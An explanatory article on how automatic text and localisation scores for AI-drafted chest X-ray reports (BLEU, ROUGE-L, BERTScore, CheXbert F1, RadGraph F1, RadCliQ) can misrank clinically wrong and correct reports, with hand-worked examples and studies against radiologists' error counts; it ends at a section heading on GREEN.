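# Measuring automated chest X-ray reports and visual grounding: how text and localisation scores can mislead

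## Chest X-ray reports, machine drafting and phrase grounding

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is a flat picture of the chest made by sending X-rays through the body onto a detector. Air lets most of the rays through and appears dark, while bone, fluid and muscle stop more of them and appear pale. The lungs therefore show up as two dark fields with the pale outline of the heart between them. The chest X-ray is the most common medical imaging examination. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, examines the picture and writes a short report for the doctor who requested the X-ray.

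Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can now write these reports, and some can mark the spot on the image that a sentence describes. The usual plan is for the model to draft a report, which a radiologist checks, edits and signs. Developers measure progress mostly with automatic scores that compare the model's text with a radiologist's report on the same X-ray, or the region the model marks with the region a radiologist marks. How well these scores can measure safety depends on what radiologists include in their reports and leave out, and on how a model learns to imitate them.

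### What a report contains

The standard chest X-ray is a front view of a standing patient, often with a side (lateral) view. Patients too ill to stand get a portable X-ray in bed. Posture affects the image because fluid sinks and air rises.

A few findings are common in reports and in the tests built on them, and Bankier and colleagues (2024) define most of them in *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*. A pleural effusion is excess fluid between the two membranes that line the lung and the chest wall. A small one blunts the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and a larger one whitens the lower part of the chest. A pneumothorax is air in that same space. On an upright film, a thin curved line marks the edge of the lung, with only air beyond it, but a pneumothorax can be hard to detect in a patient lying flat. Consolidation means that fluid or some other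 material has replaced the air in part of the lung, which shows as an even pale area. The term does not imply a particular cause. A nodule is a roundish spot up to 30 mm across, and anything larger is a mass. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, which radiologists judge mostly by width. On a standard front view of an adult, the heart should span no more than about half the chest. These findings differ greatly in urgency, since a large pneumothorax may need treatment within minutes, while a slightly enlarged heart has often been that size for years.

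The report's indication section gives the reason for the exam, and its comparison section names any earlier X-ray that the radiologist consulted. The findings section describes the image, and the impression summarises what matters most. Radiologists do not always include every section. Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues counted 187,711 reports in *CheXpert Plus* (2024), a collection from Stanford, and found that nearly all had an impression but only a quarter had a separate findings section. This is awkward because many report-writing models produce only the findings.

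Much of the text in these reports is about findings that are absent. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran two labelling programs over the reports of a Boston hospital. The reports ruled out a pneumothorax in 42,335 studies (a study is one set of images with its report) and affirmed one in 9,317. Reports mention absent findings because the doctor who ordered the X-ray is worried about a particular problem, and the report has to address it. In one sample case from *ReXrank*, a public leaderboard for report-writing models (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the patient has nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain. The indication (the stated reason for the X-ray) includes a question about free air, which can mean a hole in the gut, so the report has to mention free air even if there is none.

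Radiologists are selective about what they deny. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that is often minor, affirmations outnumber denials instead, by 45,088 to 937 in the Boston counts. Radiologists also hedge often. In *Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval*, Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues (2015) noted that both negation and uncertainty were abundant in the some 4,000 reports they indexed for the US National Library of Medicine. In one of the sample reports in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, the radiologist attributes pale areas at both lung bases to possible atelectasis and adds that infection "cannot be excluded".

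About a third of the Boston studies were labelled "No Finding", and reports on normal X-rays tend to follow a set form, which gives a model many stock sentences to learn. *MAIRA-1* (2023), which describes an early Microsoft model, reports that the outputs with the best scores were largely for normal cases. Such cases can therefore raise a model's average score considerably.

### From image to text

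MAIRA-2 (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024), the successor to that model, is a typical system. It takes each X-ray as a square of 518 by 518 pixels and divides it into 37 rows of 37 patches, or 1,369 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels. An image encoder, a neural network already trained on X-rays, turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes its content. A small second network, the adapter, converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The language model can then process the 1,369 "visual tokens" alongside ordinary text.

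Both kinds of token go into one prompt. It always contains the current front view and, when available, the side view, the previous front view, the previous report, and the indication, technique and comparison sections for the current exam. "N/A" replaces any missing text section.

The language model then writes the report one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the software picks one and moves on. The probability of a whole report is the product of the steps:

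P(report | inputs) = P(w₁ | inputs) × P(w₂ | w₁, inputs) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, inputs)

Training adjusts the adapter and the language model so that this product is high for reports that radiologists wrote. MAIRA-2 was trained on about 511,000 examples from 226,000 patients. The formula does not measure whether a report is true. The model learns what a radiologist would probably write next, and radiologists write many things that the current image alone cannot support.

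Bannur and colleagues demonstrated the consequence by retraining MAIRA-2 without earlier X-rays, earlier reports or the comparison section. The model still described change over time at close to the 75% rate found in the dataset, although it had no earlier exam to compare with. These statements are hallucinations in the strict sense, because they could not have come from the input. A version trained without lateral (side) views still referred to one about as often as real reports do (36%). When the team included lateral views and the technique section in training, unfounded mentions fell to 5.1%, presumably because the model could learn when there was no lateral view to mention. The team still suspected that MAIRA-2 relied on the text sections as a shortcut and did not make full use of the additional images.

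Newer systems use far more data. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) describe MAIRA-X, which they developed with 2.4 million studies from the Mayo Clinic and designed to follow tubes and catheters from one X-ray to the next.

### Phrase grounding and grounded reports

MAIRA-2 can also give locations, in two different tasks. One is phrase grounding, in which the model receives an X-ray and a phrase such as "small left pleural effusion" and returns one or more boxes around the region the phrase describes. The effusion is given, so the model does not have to decide whether there is one.

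To produce a grounded report, the model has to write the findings and place the boxes itself. Bannur and colleagues define a grounded report as a list of sentences, each describing at most one observation and carrying zero or more boxes. A sentence needs no box if it rules out a finding ("No pneumothorax"), describes a normal lung, or reports an abnormality too widespread to localise.

The model generates boxes the same way it generates text, one token at a time. The developers divided the image into a grid of 100 columns and 100 rows and added a token to the vocabulary for each column and each row. After a sentence about a nodule, for example, the model can produce four of these tokens, which give the column and row of the box's top left corner and then those of its bottom right corner. The box is a further prediction, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that it marks the pixels that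 led the model to write the sentence.

Grounded reports can include incorrect sentences, an error that phrase grounding rules out by starting from phrases known to be correct. On GR-Bench, a private set of American X-rays with boxes, 69% of the boxed sentences that agreed with the reference report also had their boxes in the right place. Of all boxed sentences, including those the reference did not support, 34% had both the right words and the right location. A good phrase grounding score is therefore a poor guide to how often a box in a finished report marks something real.

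### The public collections and how a test works

Most published comparisons use the same few public datasets. *CCS* (2026), a paper on report generation, uses the three that Zhang and colleagues chose for their 2024 leaderboard.

| Collection | Origin | Images | Reports | Studies in the ReXrank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 377,110 | 227,835 | 2,347 |
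| IU X-ray | Two hospital systems in Indiana | 7,470 | 3,955 | 590 |
| CheXpert Plus | Stanford | 223,228 | 187,711 | 200 |

*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the Boston collection, which covers 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. Radiologists dictated the reports during routine work, and a third of the images came from portable machines. The version of the official test set that Bannur and colleagues used had 2,461 samples from only 285 patients, so the same people appear repeatedly. IU X-ray has one report per patient, according to *RTEX*, so a model has no earlier exam to use for comparison. The official test reports for CheXpert Plus are not public, so researchers use the 200 studies in the validation set instead.

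For each study in ReXrank, the organisers give the model the images and clinical context, such as the patient's age band and sex, the indication and the comparison line. The model writes a report, and software computes eight scores by comparing it with the reference report, which the radiologist wrote at the time. Models are ranked by their average scores over all studies. Zhang and colleagues also keep a private set of 10,000 studies from 67 American sites, because a model trained on Boston reports may do well on more Boston reports and worse elsewhere. The procedure uses the reference report as its standard and doesn't check later CT scans or patient outcomes.

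### One radiologist's report as the right answer

Chambon and colleagues provide some evidence on how well a report stands in for the image. They used software to extract 14 labels, mostly findings, from Stanford reports and compared them with labels from radiologists. They scored agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false findings. The best version reached 0.93 against radiologists who had read the reports, but no version scored above 0.44 against radiologists who had read only the images. The software evidently extracted the labels well from the text, so the low scores reflect disagreement between the reports and the radiologists who read only the images.

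Chambon and colleagues infer that reports may not contain everything needed to tell whether a finding is present. But omissions cannot explain all of the mismatch between the reports and the image readings. If they did, the image readers would have confirmed nearly every finding the reports listed, but they confirmed only 44% on average across the labels. Some of the mismatch comes from counting hedged findings as present, some probably from information that only the reporting radiologists had, and some must be plain disagreement. The image comparison also covered only 154 cases, few of which can have involved the rarer findings.

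It is also hard to interpret a report that doesn't mention a finding. For 79% of the Stanford images, the report does not mention cardiomegaly either way, and the comparison counted all of these as "no". Often that is right, because the radiologist saw a normal heart and didn't comment on it. But sometimes the radiologist missed something. Reviewers working for Sharma and colleagues found at least one omission in 8.0% of radiologist-written reports.

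Wording also varies with personal and local habit. Johnson and colleagues note that the Boston templates changed over the years and that radiologists could override them. One radiologist writes that the heart size is normal, another that the cardiac silhouette is unremarkable, and a model that uses one phrase where the reference report has the other has made no medical error. Bannur and colleagues warn that scores developed on the Boston reports may be less reliable on reports from a Spanish hospital, where the reporting style is quite different.

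Reports also contain information that the image does not. Alfattni (2026) points out in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* that radiologists also draw on the patient's history, earlier exams and laboratory results. In one Boston report, the radiologist wrote that a "hydropneumothorax previously seen" is harder to assess on the new film, which no one could have known from that film alone. Among the MAIRA-2 test cases with an earlier exam, 92% of the reference reports made some comparison over time. A model that receives only the current X-ray can match those sentences only by guessing, and a correct guess of "unchanged" scores the same as a real observation. The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes CXR-PRO, a version of the Boston reports with references to earlier exams removed, which was intended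 to stop models from inventing comparisons. This makes the test fairer to the model, but the reports no longer tell doctors whether the patient is getting better.

MAIRA-2's results suggest that agreement with a reference report can differ substantially from a radiologist's judgement. On GR-Bench, an automatic check found support in the reference report for somewhat over 70% of the model's sentences. A thoracic radiologist reviewing the drafts for twenty random cases from the same set accepted 123 of 135 sentences (91%) without changes. Twenty cases and one reader make a small sample, and the automatic check is strict, failing a sentence for a single wrong detail. Still, some of the unsupported sentences were probably acceptable. The radiologist's most common correction was to add a finding missing from the draft, and comparison with a reference report reveals such an omission only if the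 reference includes that finding.

A score computed from the reference report alone can measure only how closely a draft resembles that report, not whether the draft would lead to the right care. Suppose the radiologist who wrote the reference overlooked a nodule. A draft that mentions the nodule loses marks for an unsupported sentence, although the patient may well need a CT scan, while a draft that also overlooks it loses none.

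## What the text scores count, worked by hand

The automatic text scores compare different things: exact words, approximate word meanings, a fixed list of findings, or a small diagram of findings and body parts. The differences are easiest to follow on one short example. Suppose the reference report, in lower case and without punctuation, is "there is a small left pleural effusion no pneumothorax", and three models produce these candidates:

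- Candidate A: "there is a small right pleural effusion no pneumothorax"
- Candidate B: "there is a small left pleural effusion pneumothorax"
- Candidate C: "minor fluid at the left lung base without pneumothorax"

Candidate A puts the fluid on the wrong side, a serious error if someone later drains it. Candidate B leaves out the word "no" and so wrongly reports a collapsed lung. Candidate C is correct, though in different words, and any doctor would choose it.

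### BLEU and ROUGE-L

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, describe how it differs from a plain count of matches. Each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once (this is "clipping"), so a candidate that repeats "pneumothorax" three times gets one match out of three. A brevity penalty lowers the score of short candidates, which could otherwise do well by including only safe words. For a candidate of c words and a reference of r words:

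pₙ = clipped n-gram matches / n-grams in the candidate

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs. Eight of Candidate A's nine words are in the reference, so p₁ = 8/9. Of its eight pairs, only "small right" and "right pleural" are not, so p₂ = 6/8. The lengths are equal and there is no penalty:

BLEU-2(A) = √(8/9 × 6/8) = √0.667 = 0.82

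All eight words of Candidate B are in the reference, and so are six of its seven pairs. It is one word short, which gives a penalty of exp(1 − 9/8) = 0.88:

BLEU-2(B) = 0.88 × √(8/8 × 6/7) = 0.88 × 0.93 = 0.82

Candidate C shares only "left" and "pneumothorax" with the reference, so p₁ = 2/9. It shares no word pairs, so p₂ = 0 and the whole score is 0. Some software smooths the counts so that a single zero does not make the whole score 0, but C would still come far behind.

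Papers on report generation often give BLEU-4, which also counts runs of three and four words. This lowers Candidate A's score to 0.60 but Candidate B's only to 0.77. The invented pneumothorax in B scores much higher than the wrong side in A because the missing "no" is near the end of the text, a position that has no medical significance but breaks fewer long runs.

ROUGE-L comes from research on automatic summaries. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, based it on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words and the candidate n:

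R = LCS/m, P = LCS/n, F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

R is recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers, and P is precision, the share of the candidate that the reference supports. With β = 1, the two count equally. Candidates A and B each have a common subsequence of eight words with the reference, but B is shorter, so its F is 0.94 and A's is 0.89. C has a common subsequence of two words and an F of 0.22. In the summarisation contests that Lin worked with, β was so large that only recall counted. With that setting, A and B would tie at 0.89.

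Lin's own example shows the same weakness. The sentence "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 against the reference "police killed the gunman", although it reverses who killed whom.

Two related scores, METEOR and CIDEr, also appear in this literature. METEOR matches single words but also accepts word stems, synonyms and paraphrases from lookup tables, so Candidate C might get some credit for "minor". *CIDEr* (2014) gives an n-gram less weight the more images in the dataset have it in their descriptions, so a stock phrase gets little weight even when changing it reverses the diagnosis.

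### BERTScore

BERTScore measures how similar words are instead of counting exact matches. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers (a vector) that depends on the surrounding text. BERTScore then pairs every word in one text with the most similar word in the other. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two words' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

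R = average, over reference words, of the best similarity found in the candidate

P = average, over candidate words, of the best similarity found in the reference

F = 2PR / (P + R)

This helps with paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although the second is closer in meaning. They tested their score on translations and image captions, where it correlated with human judgements better than BLEU did.

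In a radiology report, though, words with opposite consequences can have very similar vectors, as "left" and "right" do because they occur in nearly the same contexts. No one can compute the vectors by hand, but assumed values show the scale of the problem. If "left" and "right" have a similarity of 0.9 and every other word matches perfectly, Candidate A scores (8 + 0.9)/9 = 0.99. If the closest word in Candidate B to the missing "no" has a similarity of 0.7, B's recall is 0.97, its precision is 1 and its F is 0.98. Candidate C could score as high only if "fluid", "lung" and "base" all had near-perfect matches.

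An optional weighting for rare words may make this worse. Each word's weight is −log of the share of reference reports that contain it. If 95% of reports contain "no", its weight is 0.05, while a word found in 1% of reports has a weight of 4.6. "No" can be the only word that distinguishes a normal lung from a collapsed one, yet it then counts about a ninetieth as much as the rarer word.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues also observed that BERTScore values span a much narrower range in practice than the cosine's theoretical −1 to 1. They recommend rescaling each value x to (x − b)/(1 − b), where the baseline b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. This makes the scores easier to read and leaves the ranking of the candidates unchanged.

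### CheXbert F1

CheXbert (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) is a program that reads a report and fills in 14 labels: 12 abnormalities, one for support devices such as tubes, and "No Finding". It marks each abnormality as positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned in the report). The team trained it first on the output of an older rule-based labeller, then on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists.

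The software scores a candidate report by labelling both it and the reference report, reducing each label to yes or no, and counting how the labels compare. A true positive (TP) is a label that is yes in both reports, a false positive (FP) is yes only in the candidate, and a false negative (FN) is yes only in the reference.

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The reference's only positive label is pleural effusion. Candidate A gets the same label, because the labels do not record the side, so its F1 is 1.00. Candidate B is positive for both effusion and pneumothorax, so its F1 is 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. Candidate C's F1 is 1.00 if the program labels "fluid at the left lung base" as an effusion, and 0 if it does not.

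Many papers use only five of the labels. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) does so to stay consistent with earlier work. Its five are atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and pleural effusion. Because pneumothorax (collapsed lung) is not among them, Candidate B scores 1.00 on the five-label version even though its text includes an invented pneumothorax.

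There are two ways to average F1 over a test set. The micro average adds up the counts for all labels and computes one F1, so common findings dominate. The macro average computes an F1 for each label and takes the mean, so each label counts the same however rare it is. Suppose a test set has 40 effusions and 2 pneumothoraces. A model finds 36 of the effusions, reports 4 that are not there, and misses both pneumothoraces. Its F1 is 0.90 for effusion and 0 for pneumothorax. The micro average is 72/(72 + 4 + 6) = 0.88, which looks good, but the macro average is 0.45.

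Real systems show the same gap. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues, 2025) lists micro and macro scores of 0.581 and 0.416 for MAIRA-2 on the Boston test set, and 0.323 and 0.219 for the paper's own much smaller model. To interpret a "CheXbert F1" score, readers need to know which average was used and how many labels it covers.

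The labeller also makes mistakes. Smit and colleagues measured its average F1 against radiologists' labels on 687 Boston reports as 0.798, close to the 0.805 that one radiologist reached against another. Scores for individual labels ranged from 0.94 for atelectasis and 0.93 for pneumothorax down to 0.53 for "Pleural Other", a catch-all label for the lung's lining. The lung lesion label, which includes nodules and masses, reached only 0.66. A candidate report can therefore lose marks for a nodule it described correctly because the labeller mislabelled one of the two reports.

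### RadGraph F1

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) designed *RadGraph* to capture more than a short list of conditions. Their program marks the meaningful words in a report as entities of four types: anatomy, and observations that are definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. It then links entities with three relations. "Modify" connects a describing word to what it describes, "located at" connects an observation to a body part, and "suggestive of" connects one observation to another that it implies.

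A plausible graph of the reference has five entities. "Small" and "effusion" are observations present, "left" and "pleural" are anatomy, and "pneumothorax" is an observation absent because of the word "no", which is not itself an entity. The graph also has three relations: "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural".

An entity matches when both its word and its type agree with the reference. Candidate A has "right" where the reference has "left", so four of its five entities match and its entity F1 is 0.80. Candidate B has all the right words, but its "pneumothorax" is present instead of absent, so its F1 is also 0.80. Candidate C has six entities (minor, fluid, left, lung, base, pneumothorax), of which "left" and the absent "pneumothorax" match, so its F1 is 2 × 2/(6 + 5) = 0.36. Unlike BLEU, RadGraph counts "without pneumothorax" and "no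 pneumothorax" as the same statement, but it gives no credit for "fluid" where the reference has "effusion".

Versions of RadGraph F1 treat relations differently. The earliest computed one F1 for entities and another for relations, then averaged them, according to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *RadEval*, a free software package that gathers these scores. They warn that this can overstate agreement. For example, all three of Candidate B's relations match, so its average is (0.80 + 1.00)/2 = 0.90. Candidate A loses one relation along with its entity, so its average is 0.73.

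Delbrouck and colleagues defined three increasingly strict versions. The first compares entities and their types, as above. The second also requires agreement on whether the entity has any relation, and the third requires the same relation to the same partner. One of their models scored 37.1, 34.7 and 23.5 out of 100 for the same set of reports.

| Score | A: wrong side | B: invented pneumothorax | C: correct, reworded |
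|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (β = 1) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 or 0 |
| CheXbert F1, 5 labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 or 0 |
| RadGraph F1, entities | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| RadGraph F1, entities and relations averaged | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

None of these scores ranks Candidate C alone in first place. At best, it ties with a report that puts the fluid on the wrong side.

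### Where the errors disappear

Text scores can miss important differences in severity. If "small" in the reference becomes "tiny", almost nothing changes for the patient, but if it becomes "large", the patient may need a drain. Both edits change one word, so both score 0.82 on BLEU-2, 0.89 on ROUGE-L, 1.00 on CheXbert F1 and 0.80 on RadGraph entities. BERTScore could separate them, but only if its underlying model places "small" nearer to "tiny" than to "large".

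The clinical-content scores handle negation better, because negating a finding changes its label. Delbrouck and colleagues count this as a strength of RadGraph, since a candidate that contradicts the reference loses the match. But it loses only one entity, the same as for a wrong size word. In CheXbert F1, denying a finding and not mentioning it count the same, because the software reduces the labels to yes and no. A candidate that leaves out "no pneumothorax" still scores 1.00, even if the doctor ordered the X-ray to rule out pneumothorax.

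Some findings, such as free air under the diaphragm, are not among the 14 labels. Tubes are labelled only as "support devices", so a feeding tube in the lung gets the same label as one in the stomach. Xu and colleagues describe a successor, SRR-BERT, whose 55 labels reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

None of these scores accounts for urgency. They count a missed pneumothorax the same as a missed patch of atelectasis, as one false negative. RadGraph gives "small" as much weight as "pneumothorax". RaTEScore, another score in *RadEval*, gives more weight to diagnostically important entities and accepts synonyms, so researchers have known for some time that equal weighting and unrecognised synonyms are problems.

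The reference itself causes trouble when it leaves something out. Muñiz-De-León and colleagues note that radiologists may omit a visible finding that they judge irrelevant given the patient's history. An old, healed rib fracture would be typical. Suppose the fracture is really there, and a model copies the reference word for word and adds "old right rib fracture". The text now has thirteen words, of which nine match, and twelve pairs, of which eight match:

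BLEU-2 = √(9/13 × 8/12) = 0.68

ROUGE-L falls to 0.82 and RadGraph entity F1 to 10/14 = 0.71. CheXbert F1 falls to 0.67 because "fracture" is now a false positive. All three scores are lower than those of Candidate A, which puts the fluid on the wrong side, even though this report has no errors and contains more information than the reference.

Developers use the scores to train models as well as to rank them. Delbrouck and colleagues first trained a model in the usual way and then rewarded it for raising its RadGraph score. With the best of their rewards, the entity score rose from 23.0 to 37.1 and CheXbert F1 on five labels rose from 44.8 to 62.2. The reports contained more of the right findings, a real improvement, but BLEU-4 rose only from 10.5 to 11.4. A model trained this way gets little or no reward for anything the score leaves out. The strictest reward, which checked every relation,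 also produced a lower CheXbert F1 (51.4) than the looser ones did.

### How normal sentences raise the average

The nine-word reference is unusually short. Real reports go on to describe a normal heart, normal bones and so on, in stock phrases. Add these fifteen words to the reference and to Candidate A: "heart size is normal mediastinal contours are unremarkable no focal consolidation no acute bony abnormality". The error is still there, but 23 of 24 words and 21 of 23 pairs now match:

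BLEU-2(A) = √(23/24 × 21/23) = 0.94

The wrong side used to cost 0.18 and now costs 0.06. It gets worse if the model misses the effusion entirely and writes "there is no pleural effusion no pneumothorax" before the same fifteen words. This candidate has one "no" too many, which clipping removes, so 21 of its 22 words match and 19 of its 21 pairs. With a brevity penalty of 0.91:

BLEU-2 = 0.91 × √(21/22 × 19/21) = 0.85

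So a report that denies the patient's only abnormality scores higher than Candidate A did on the short text. CheXbert F1 does penalise this error, giving a score of 0 because the candidate does not report an effusion and there is no true positive. RadGraph penalises it much less. If the fifteen words contain eleven entities, the reference has 16 entities in total and the candidate has 14. Of these, 13 match, so the entity F1 is 26/30 = 0.87.

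The RadGraph figures suggest that real reports follow the same pattern as the example. When Jain and colleagues ran their program over 220,763 Boston reports, it marked about 6.2 million entities. About 44% were anatomy and 13% were observations definitely absent. Only 39% were observations definitely present, including descriptive words such as "increased". More than half of the entities a candidate report can match are therefore body parts or observations marked absent.

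A model's average score also depends on the share of normal X-rays in the test set. A model that scores 0.60 on normal X-rays and 0.15 on abnormal ones would average 0.30 on a test set that is one-third normal and 0.42 on one that is 60% normal. This share can also affect CheXbert F1 on all 14 labels, because "No Finding" is one of the labels and every normal report that the model recognises as normal adds a true positive. For the same reason, a template report with identical normal text for every patient is a useful baseline for any of these scores.

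### Scored examples from a developer

Real outputs show some of the same failures. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, July 2026) compares several scores with a clinician's verdict on whether the text was acceptable. The authors work for Harrison.ai, which develops the model, and they use the examples to argue for a score of their own. Some of the outputs come from that model and the others from MedGemma, Google's open medical model. RadGraph was built on chest reports, but most of the images in these examples are not chest X-rays.

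| Output | Acceptable | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck, MedGemma: "Cervical spondylosis." | Yes | 0.819 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoulder, MedGemma: "Cannot be determined from this image." | No | 0.819 | 0 | 0 |
| Chest, Harrison.Rad: full report | Yes | 0.855 | 0.199 | 0.184 |
| Chest, MedGemma: full report | No | 0.843 | 0.187 | 0.017 |
| Pelvis, Harrison.Rad: full report | Yes | 0.899 | 0.345 | 0.275 |
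| Pelvis, MedGemma: "Pelvic asymmetry" | No | 0.812 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Neck, Harrison.Rad: full report | Yes | 0.871 | 0.284 | 0.259 |

"Cervical spondylosis" means wear in the bones and discs of the neck. The reference describes that wear at length but never uses either word, so this correct diagnosis scores exactly 0 on BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1. The refusal to answer about the shoulder also scores exactly 0 on all three, and its BERTScore matches that of the correct diagnosis to three decimal places.

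In the chest case, the patient has consolidation at the right lung base and a small right effusion. MedGemma's report states that there is no effusion and describes a different pattern in the lungs. It scores 0.012 lower than the acceptable report on both BERTScore and ROUGE-L. All seven BERTScores lie between 0.81 and 0.90, which suggests that the team did not rescale them.

Mall and colleagues conclude that no conventional score, including RadGraph F1, reliably separates correct reports from incorrect ones. Their own chest and pelvis pairs do not really support this for RadGraph F1, which was about eleven times as high for the acceptable chest report as for the other. The acceptable report was not perfect, since it described effusions on both sides where the reference has one on the right only.

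Their alternative, the Findings-Diagnosis score, starts from the entities that a newer version of RadGraph extracts, counts synonyms as matches, and gives zero credit when the candidate contradicts the reference. Its result matched the clinician's on six of the seven outputs. The exception was the long neck report, which it rejected, apparently because the two texts assigned findings to different vertebrae. A language-model judge then reversed that rejection. A developer picked these seven examples, and its own model wrote every acceptable full report, so they can show that these failures happen but not how common they are. Measuring their frequency requires radiologists to count errors in many reports. Researchers have also used this method to test composite scores such as RadCliQ and language-model judges such as GREEN.

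## Studies comparing text scores with radiologists' error counts

To find out how often a text score is wrong, researchers ask radiologists to compare candidate reports with the matching reference reports and count the errors. A good score should rank the candidates in the same order as the error counts. In the best-known study, the radiologists saw only the texts, so an "error" was any departure from the reference report, even where the reference itself was wrong.

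### Kendall's tau

The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau (τ). Take four candidate reports:

| Report | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0.9 |
| X | 1 | 0.6 |
| Y | 2 | 0.7 |
| Z | 4 | 0.2 |

Four reports make six pairs. In five of them, the report with fewer errors has the higher score. The exception is X and Y, since X has fewer errors but a lower score. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs:

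τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67

A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order and a tau of 0.2 means 60% are. Scores should rise as errors fall, so papers often print these values with a minus sign. Below, a positive value always means agreement with the radiologists.

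Many reports have the same number of errors, and most studies therefore use a version called tau-b. With C pairs in the right order, D in the wrong order, N pairs in total, Tₑ pairs tied on errors and Tₛ pairs tied on score:

τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − Tₑ)(N − Tₛ))

If X and Y each had one error, their pair would drop out of the count and tau-b would be 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91.

Both versions use only the order. Report Z could have forty errors instead of four, and tau would be the same.

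### ReXVal and the first composite score

*Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection on which most later work depends. The team drew 50 studies at random from the test portion of the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, and used the impression section of each report as the reference. For each reference, they then searched the training portion for the report that scored highest on each of four metrics: BLEU-2, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert vector similarity. The last compares the vectors that the CheXbert labeller computes for two reports, rather than its yes-or-no labels. The searches gave four candidates per reference and 200 pairs in total. Each candidate is a radiologist's report on a different X-ray, not text generated by a model.

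One reference report, for example, describes low lung volumes, crowded vessels and atelectasis at both lung bases. The candidate report with the highest BERTScore leaves out the crowded vessels, and the one with the highest RadGraph F1 leaves out both the crowded vessels and the atelectasis.

Six board-certified radiologists, all co-investigators on the project, compared the candidates with the references without knowing which score had selected which report. They counted errors in six categories:

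- a finding that is not in the reference
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier exam that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison that describes a change

For each category they counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately.

BERTScore had a tau of 0.50 against the total number of errors, and the other three scores had about 0.46. CheXbert vector similarity fell to 0.42 when only significant errors were counted, while the others barely changed. Even the best of the four scores therefore put roughly one pair in four in the wrong order.

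The team also counted the errors in the reports each score had selected, to see which types of error that score missed. Reports selected by BLEU contained an average of 0.81 false findings, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.43 for RadGraph F1. About three quarters of the false findings in the BLEU-selected reports were clinically significant. Reports selected by CheXbert vector similarity had about twice as many location errors as those selected by BLEU (0.23 against 0.11), which makes sense because CheXbert's labels do not record which side a finding is on. The differences in the other four categories were too small to interpret. The statistical tests treat six radiologists' counts of one report as six independent observations, so they overstate the certainty of these results.

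RadCliQ (Radiology Report Clinical Quality) was the team's attempt to do better by combining scores. They used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the radiologists' total error count:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

The formula uses both scores in standardised form, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. It predicts 1.64 errors for a report with average scores, 0.56 for a report one standard deviation above average on both, and 2.73 for a report one standard deviation below average on both. It explained 42% of the variation in error counts and had a tau of 0.52.

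The team left out BERTScore, even though it had the highest tau of the four, because of a separate test comparing five real report-writing models with a baseline that picked reports at random. All five models scored above the baseline on BLEU and RadGraph F1, but not all of them did on BERTScore or CheXbert vector similarity. A score can therefore be the best at ordering reports in one collection and still fail to rank real models above random selection.

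A later version, RadCliQ-v1, brings back the two omitted scores, as the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* explains. Zhang and colleagues made it the default ranking score on their ReXrank leaderboard, where they show its reciprocal so that a higher number is better.

### GREEN, a language model that counts errors

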